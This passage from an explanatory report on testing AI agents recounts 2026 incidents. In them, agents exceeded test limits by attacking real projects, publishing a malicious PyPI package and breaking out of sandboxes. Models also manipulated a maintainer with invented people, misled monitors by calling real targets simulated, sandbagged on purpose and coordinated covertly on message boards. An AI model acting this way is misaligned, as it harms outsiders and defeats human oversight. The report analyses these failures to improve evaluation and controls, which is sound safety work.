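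In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI noticed only when its general security monitoring picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. It found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

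Flaws in the test were partly responsible. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could not solve the exercise within the rules, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. However, agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

Anthropic found four similar incidents in cyber tests built by a partner. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In one test, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular describes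 how such a coincidence arose in a test it built. Its engineers picked a fictional company name, and their background check missed a little-known real domain.

Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of anything this serious. They had never included a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. The company had also trained two versions of Mythos 5 and given only one of them practice on tasks designed to teach limits, such as impossible tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure. The version without this practice scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers this a mistake, which suggests that the difference between the versions mattered even though the tests could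 not distinguish it from chance.

### Replaying the attack

Testers can investigate a rare failure by restarting a run shortly before it happened and changing one thing. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) did this for the attack on the open-source project. They stopped the run just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and took the summary of its work that the software would normally give it to continue from. They then edited the summary and let the model carry on in a simulation without internet access.

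The edits stated or implied that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Even with 16 of them, Mythos 5 attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. Yet with about four edits in place, it usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would do harm. Asking an agent about its limits is therefore a poor test of whether it will keep to them.

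Anthropic's replays of the same run gave a similar result. Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 stopped on its own in 2% of continuations from the middle or later stages of the attack. In a separate test with added evidence that its targets were real, it stopped in 5%.

In its reasoning traces, Mythos 5 repeatedly described its targets as simulated. In July, Anthropic accepted such statements about the PyPI attack and concluded that the model had attacked because it thought the internet was part of the exercise. Anthropic had withdrawn that explanation by September, after its researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, without the rest of the run. These copies were much more likely to interpret the evidence as coming from a real system. The reasoning also misled an automated monitor, which flagged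 only about 1% of the model's actions with the trace and about 50% without it.

### Test awareness

Mythos 5 mistakenly called its surroundings simulated, though this would have been true in most tests. Test awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Researchers can search reasoning traces for remarks such as "this looks like an evaluation", though a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. They can also ask a model to judge whether a transcript comes from a test, or look for a corresponding pattern in the model's activations.

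In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models directly whether 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets came from tests or real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, meaning it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real case 83% of the time. People scored 0.92. Both found tests easier to recognise in transcripts of agents at work than in ordinary chats.

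How often the models of 2026 recognise that they are being tested depends heavily on how convincing the test is, so no single rate describes a model. Test awareness is common enough to spoil experiments, and Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in the replays they analysed, a large improvement on earlier Anthropic models. But its reasoning also mentioned more often that it might be in an alignment test, which the researchers think may explain part of the improvement.

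Experiments that reduce test awareness support this suspicion. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's reasoning often mentioned that it was being evaluated, and covert actions became more common when the researchers made it less aware of this. Anthropic reported in the same year that suppressing internal signals of test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 made some kinds of misbehaviour more frequent.

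Tests can greatly understate how often an agent breaks rules if it behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose the port's agent breaks a rule in 10% of the runs it treats as real and in 1% of those it recognises as tests of its conduct. If it recognises 80% of the port's tests, the measured rate will be 2.8% (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%), less than a third of the 10% rate in real work.

An agent may also behave worse in a test it recognises as a simulation, because it may treat harm as acceptable when nobody is real. Anthropic rebuilt its cyber incident as a simulation and reviewed the runs in which models did something severely harmful. In every one, the model reasoned as if at least part of the situation was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs, and only the people or bots in it as fake in the other 24%. A test may therefore overstate the danger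 from an agent that correctly infers that nobody can get hurt, and understate it if the agent infers that it is being graded.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model's output describes the situation as a simulation. This is sensible, since Mythos 5 produced the same excuse when its targets were real. Good behaviour deserves much less weight if the model has detected the test.

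### Covert underperformance

A model can also do badly on purpose without saying so, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Alexander Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research gave models multiplication problems and a document describing the consequences of their scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved almost all the problems when the document gave it a reason to do well, but only about a third when the document said the developers would remove its knowledge of arithmetic if it scored above 50%. The researchers designed the situation to provoke sandbagging, so the result doesn't establish how often models sandbag in ordinary tests.

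Testers can account for an open refusal because they know the agent hasn't answered. If an agent hides that it is holding back, its low score looks like a lack of ability.

Red teams increasingly use agents to look for weaknesses, so the same behaviour could make their own tools unreliable. If the port asked an agent to find ways to get a package past its scanner and the agent stopped trying, the port would receive a short list of weaknesses and might conclude that the scanner was good. It could run part of the work twice with different stated purposes and compare the results. A difference would show that the stated purpose mattered. Equal results would be less informative, because the agent might be holding back in both cases.

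### Realism against containment

Testers want an agent's test environment to be realistic, but the incidents of 2026 happened because parts of it were real. UK AISI allowed internet access partly because a capable human attacker would have it. The institute had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and says it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough. It now requires testers to justify internet access instead of granting it by default, and it is building monitoring that can block an action during a run.

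In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases outside cyber exercises in which Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, or bypassed a fee or an access token requirement to reach data. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal. Willison (2026) quotes a New York Times report that agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company then cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

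That protects outsiders but makes the tests less realistic. Live sites change, break, charge fees and return unexpected results, while a copy contains only the obstacles and hostile text that someone thought to include. Several of the October cases began when Claude met an ordinary obstacle, such as a fee. An offline test would have shown how Claude responded to that fee only if someone had thought to build it into the copy.

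A simulated copy is also easier for a model to recognise as a test. Anthropic notes that a language model writes the simulated people's messages in its tests, and that these can sound machine-written. The company also suggests that models may tend to conclude they are in a simulation because so much of their training takes place in one. Cutting off the internet could therefore make models more likely to realise they are being tested, and make the remaining results harder to interpret.

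Testers can recover some of the realism. They can allow access to a short list of sites whose owners have agreed, or replay recorded pages. They can also stop a run when it becomes dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. The classifier blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Testers don't see what the agent would have done next in the stopped run, but they could continue from the same point in a simulation, as the institute did with Mythos 5.

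When the two aims conflict, containment should come first. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. The argument is even stronger for a security agency. If the port tested its agent on the live customs database, a failed test could release a container that the police were watching.

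### From one agent to a team

An agency may test one agent and then deploy several that divide the work. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Mert Cemri and colleagues identified 14 ways such teams fail. In some, one agent withheld information from another or ignored what another told it. In others, no agent properly checked the result. Testing an agent alone can't show whether it will withhold information from other agents.

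Teams of agents might also suffer from what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else.

Suppose the port has three agents handle each hold. Tested alone, each agent checks who placed the hold in 90% of cases. If they kept that rate independently, all three would skip the check only once in 1,000 holds. But if each checks only 40% of the time because the others might do it, all three will skip it about 22% of the time (0.6³). Tests of single agents would not reveal the drop from 90% to 40%.

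Agents can also share methods that none of them was tested with. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a cyber test. The agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. Redwood Research counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files between the evening of July 8 and the end of July 13. In the first message, an agent asked for help with an impossible task.

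Something similar happened on a smaller scale in the British exercise. One agent left public notes on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used them. Runs that share notes aren't independent trials, so the 3/n bound on a failure rate doesn't apply to them. Testers who want that bound have to keep the runs apart, then run a separate test of the agents working as a team.

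### What an agent test can support

Results can vary greatly between model versions and between environments. Anthropic tested several Claude models in its simulated cyber exercise and on a set of coding tasks that they could finish only by probing or breaking out of the sandbox, the isolated environment they worked in.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the cyber exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
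|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

An agency that looked only at the cyber exercise would think Sonnet 4.6 slightly safer than Mythos 5.1, but the sandbox test strongly suggests the opposite. The absolute rates also depend on the set-up. Anthropic expects the rates in the cyber exercise to be higher than in a fixed environment, because the simulation software tried to provoke bad behaviour.

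Testing a model alone doesn't measure how the product behaves with safeguards outside the model. A safeguard that works well with one agent may do little for another. Anthropic calculated that Claude Code's permission classifier would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident, but only 7% of the actions in an incident involving an internal research model.

Anyone making a claim based on an agent test therefore has to specify the model version, tools, permissions and environment. The port could state that in 300 separate runs, a named version of its agent never released a police hold. The agent could read emails and customs records and release holds, it worked in a copy of the port's system with no internet access, and testers had planted hostile instructions in a third of the invoices. The port should report these conditions and how often the agent mentioned a test in its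 reasoning. This result would support a failure rate below about 1% for runs of that kind. If the vendor updates the model, or the port gives the agent a web browser or a second agent to work with, the testers will have to repeat the runs.

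## Using the three checks together

A port that runs all three checks can use the results of each to improve the others. Suppose testers discover that the cargo model misses packages hidden in refrigerated containers. Engineers may need months to fix the model, but inspectors can start opening a random sample of refrigerated containers the next day, including ones the model cleared. Supervisors can also plant the testers' successful disguises among the officers' cases and measure how many the officers catch.

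Explanations can suggest tests. If the model seems to react to the serial number that a scanner prints on its X-rays, testers can cover the number and rerun the images. Officers' decisions can also expose faults in the model. If a third of the flags that officers reject concern a single shipping route, somebody should check how the model treats that route. But officers can be wrong too, and the port learns whether a rejection was right only if inspectors open the container anyway. Inspectors should therefore open a random sample of the containers that officers clear.

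### When one check weakens another

A fluent explanation can make a reviewer more willing to accept a wrong output, and a clean test report could have the same effect. An officer who reads that the model flagged all 300 packages that testers hid may stop worrying about the containers it clears, even though smugglers can hide packages in ways the testers didn't try.

One remedy is to hide the explanation from reviewers at first. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, plan oversight for a fictional robot company that wants an AI agent to write its product code. Two engineers review every safety-relevant change, and neither sees the agent's explanation on the first pass. The plan includes a trial that compares how many faults reviewers catch with and without the explanation. Barrett and colleagues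 acknowledge that the agent can still steer a reviewer's attention, because it also writes the short description attached to each change.

Sharing results also makes the checks more alike. If engineers retrain the port's model on officers' decisions, the model will learn the officers' mistakes along with their knowledge. If officers look only for the disguises that testers found, they will miss any others.

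### What a second check is worth

If two checks each miss 10% of harmful cases, and their misses are unrelated, 1% of harmful cases get past both (0.1 × 0.1). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth", and gives the general rule of multiplying the miss rates of all the layers.

Now suppose that a tenth of the harmful cases are hard for both checks, perhaps because those smugglers have perfect paperwork. Each check misses 82% of the hard cases and 2% of the rest, so each still misses 10% overall (0.1 × 82% + 0.9 × 2%). Together they miss

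0.1 × 0.82² + 0.9 × 0.02² = 0.0676

or about 6.8%. Out of 1,000 harmful cases, about 68 get past both checks instead of 10, and nearly all of them are hard ones. A third check with the same weakness would reduce the share only to 5.5%. An agency that had measured each check separately would see 10% in every case and couldn't tell that the checks overlapped.

In general, if m₁(x) and m₂(x) are the chances that each check misses case x, then

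share missed by both = m₁m₂ + Cov(m₁(x), m₂(x))

where m₁ and m₂ are the overall miss rates. The covariance is positive when the same cases tend to be hard for both checks. It is negative when one check is strong where the other is weak, and the pair then does better than two unrelated checks would. A weak check can therefore be a better addition than a strong one.

| Second check | Missed by the second check alone | Missed by both |
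|---|---|---|
| Misses exactly the same cases as the first | 10% | 10% |
| Finds the same cases hard | 10% | 6.8% |
| Misses 30% of hard and easy cases alike | 30% | 3% |
| Misses unrelated cases | 10% | 1% |

These figures assume that both checks cover every case and that either can stop it. They don't apply at the port, where officers see only the cases the model has flagged and their misses add to the model's. An agency also can't multiply the miss rates for explanations, review and red-teaming, because an explanation stops nothing by itself and red-teamers usually finish before the real cases arrive. Every extra check also produces more false alarms.

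Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the overlap between automatic checks on 1,119 proposed agent actions, 560 of which a sound system should block. One check was a list of 174 rules for detecting suspicious patterns in an action's text. The others were language models acting as judges.

| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if unrelated | Missed by both, measured |
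|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Judges from different companies overlapped nearly as much as judges from the same company. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule list's misses by 20%, but they caught nothing that a panel of three judges would have missed.

The rules and the judge did about as well together as two unrelated checks would, but this result rests on seven cases that both missed, too few to prove that the checks are unrelated. The rules also missed 52.9% of harmful actions in a set of cases they weren't written for. Nobody tried to evade the checks in this experiment, and an attacker who knew the rules could word a command so that none of them matched.

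A check's score can also depend on the person who handles its referrals. One judge missed 9.8% of the harmful actions, or 1.4% if referring an action to a person counted as catching it. The lower figure is meaningful only if somebody reads the referral and stops the action.

### What makes checks independent

Using different data for each check probably matters most in security work. Everyone who approved the operation against the Chinese ship relied on the same mistaken report. An officer who weighs a container has evidence that doesn't depend on the manifest, which could be forged.

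Having different people carry out the checks helps less if they have the same training and see the same file. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 programmers or teams separately wrote a program to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than unrelated errors would explain. Some inputs are harder to handle correctly, whoever writes the program.

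AI models can also make the same errors as one another. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study in which Nogueira and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Combining five programs by majority vote improved results less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. The paper also cites research which found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models that resemble it. A vendor that uses one model to build a system, attack it and review its actions may therefore miss many of the same problems at each step.

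Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, look for such overlap among seven techniques for making AI systems safe. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail in one case in ten billion if their failures were unrelated, but in one case in ten if they always failed together. Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that many of the seven techniques could fail under the same conditions. They recommend that researchers often favour a less reliable technique if it fails in different circumstances from the others, which is also why the 30% check in the table is a good addition.

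Shared incentives can make otherwise independent checks miss the same fault. If the testers, reviewers and engineers all answer to a manager who has promised to launch the system by June, all three have a reason to overlook a fault that would delay the launch.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965 and that industries such as aerospace and carmaking have since adopted it. The case starts with a claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. Its writers also record defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false.

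Feakins and colleagues criticise AI developers for relying too heavily on finding no problems in tests just before release. They argue that aircraft are safe because engineers reduced the risks throughout the design, not because test planes don't crash. They also warn of "paper safety", in which a document merely rubber-stamps a decision.

Barrett and colleagues use a fictional company to show how a safety case can do more than that. The case's main claim is that the company's coding agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. In writing out the argument, they had to mark the evidence for human and automated oversight of the code as "to be gathered", so they changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for the missing controls and evidence.

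A cyber-defence team could write a similar case for an agent that reads network alerts and proposes isolating suspicious computers from the network. An analyst approves each isolation. The team's main claim is that, over the next three months, this version of the agent will not take an essential service, such as the login server, offline.

| Supporting claim | Evidence from the three checks | What remains open |
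|---|---|---|
| The agent rarely proposes isolating a healthy computer | Explanations can expose bad cues, and analysts' rejections can reveal repeated errors | The error rate, which needs trials on past alerts with known outcomes |
| An intruder can't use the agent to cause an outage | Red-teaming finds attacks that work and measures the effort they take | Attacks that nobody tried |
| Analysts reject harmful proposals | Planted errors measure how many they catch | Errors unlike the planted ones |
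| The agent isn't concealing its actions | Monitors that read its reasoning and actions may find signs of concealment | A clean record is weak evidence |
| A mistake that everyone misses can't stop an essential service | None | The whole claim |

Suppose the agent proposes 100 isolations a day, or about 9,000 in three months. If 300 trials on randomly chosen past alerts produced no errors, a 1% error rate would still be plausible, which would mean about 90 wrong proposals. Analysts who caught 90% of them would let nine through, and one of those could isolate the login server. More trials and better analysts would reduce that number, but they couldn't support the last claim in the table.

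### Limits that work without judgment

The team can support that claim by restricting the agent's permissions. If the agent's account has no right to isolate the login server, the command will fail whether the agent is mistaken, misled or malicious. This is stronger than a rule that blocks commands containing dangerous words, because rewording a command doesn't give the account new rights.

The team could also allow at most 20 isolations in any hour and have each one expire after an hour unless an analyst renews it. The agent could then keep no more than about 20 computers offline without a further human decision, however badly it behaved. A ten-minute delay before the agent disables somebody's account would give the analyst time to cancel. Before deleting a file, the system could save a copy where the agent can't reach it. Investigators need logs to establish what to reverse, though logs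 don't prevent harm and are reliable only if the agent can't edit them.

Barrett and colleagues use similar limits. The company's robots have physical limits that no code can override, and the agent can't write to the systems that check its work. After any change to the model, its software or its permissions, the agent may only propose code until the company has retested the agent. If the company confirms that the agent has schemed against it, it suspends the agent and withdraws everything the agent contributed since the last verified version. Some of that code may already be in a product by then, so withdrawing it works best alongside limits that apply beforehand.

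All of these limits have drawbacks. If an intruder takes over the login server, the agent can't isolate it and must wait for a person. If no analyst is on duty overnight, an infected laptop may reconnect when its isolation expires. People still have to judge where to set the limits, but they can do so in advance, without interpreting what the agent is doing.

The limits also have to be enforced. An agent can ignore an instruction to leave a server alone, and Barrett and colleagues list as a weakness that one of their own exclusions is a policy with no enforcement yet. Even enforced limits can have flaws, as when OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment, so red-teamers should attack the limits as well as the agent.

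### Who checks the checkers

An agency that buys a model has to trust much of what the developer reports about it. Barrett and colleagues note that customers would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, which they could build into their own, but developers don't currently provide one. Outside auditors could check some of the developer's claims.

In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, the first American state law to require such audits. Large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as such, whichever is later. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's requirements for its safety framework. The framework is a published document that covers the company's cybersecurity, its governance, and how it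 assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including those from its internal use of models. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law also sets requirements for auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of reports. California and New York have similar laws on frontier AI but don't require audits.

The White House commitments have earlier dates but fewer rules. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that under the accord, each company should have internal controls, a team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work, and a board committee that oversees the results. The controls should monitor models'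 capabilities and alignment during training and use, and cover cyber, biological and chemical risks.

In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for the controls by January 31, 2027. The auditors may therefore start before the standards exist. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that no date has been set for the auditors to finish.

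| | Illinois SB 315 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Law | Voluntary |
| Audit date | Yearly from 2028 | Hire an auditor by the end of 2026, with no date for finishing |
| What the auditor examines | Compliance with the law's framework requirements | Whether the company's controls work |
| Who may audit | Rules on competence and conflicts of interest | Undefined |

The last row matters because developers choose and pay their auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two companies could meet the same White House commitment with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls, or agree on a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the warning is sound. A yearly audit can also go out of date when a developer releases a new model. Desai mentions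 a new certification scheme for AI agents with quarterly retesting.

Neither arrangement covers most of what a security agency needs to know. According to Latham & Watkins, the Illinois law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. Even an excellent audit of a developer wouldn't show whether the cyber-defence team had given its agent too many permissions, or how many planted errors its analysts had caught. The team would need an outsider to check the team's records, plant new errors and try to make the agent isolate the login server.
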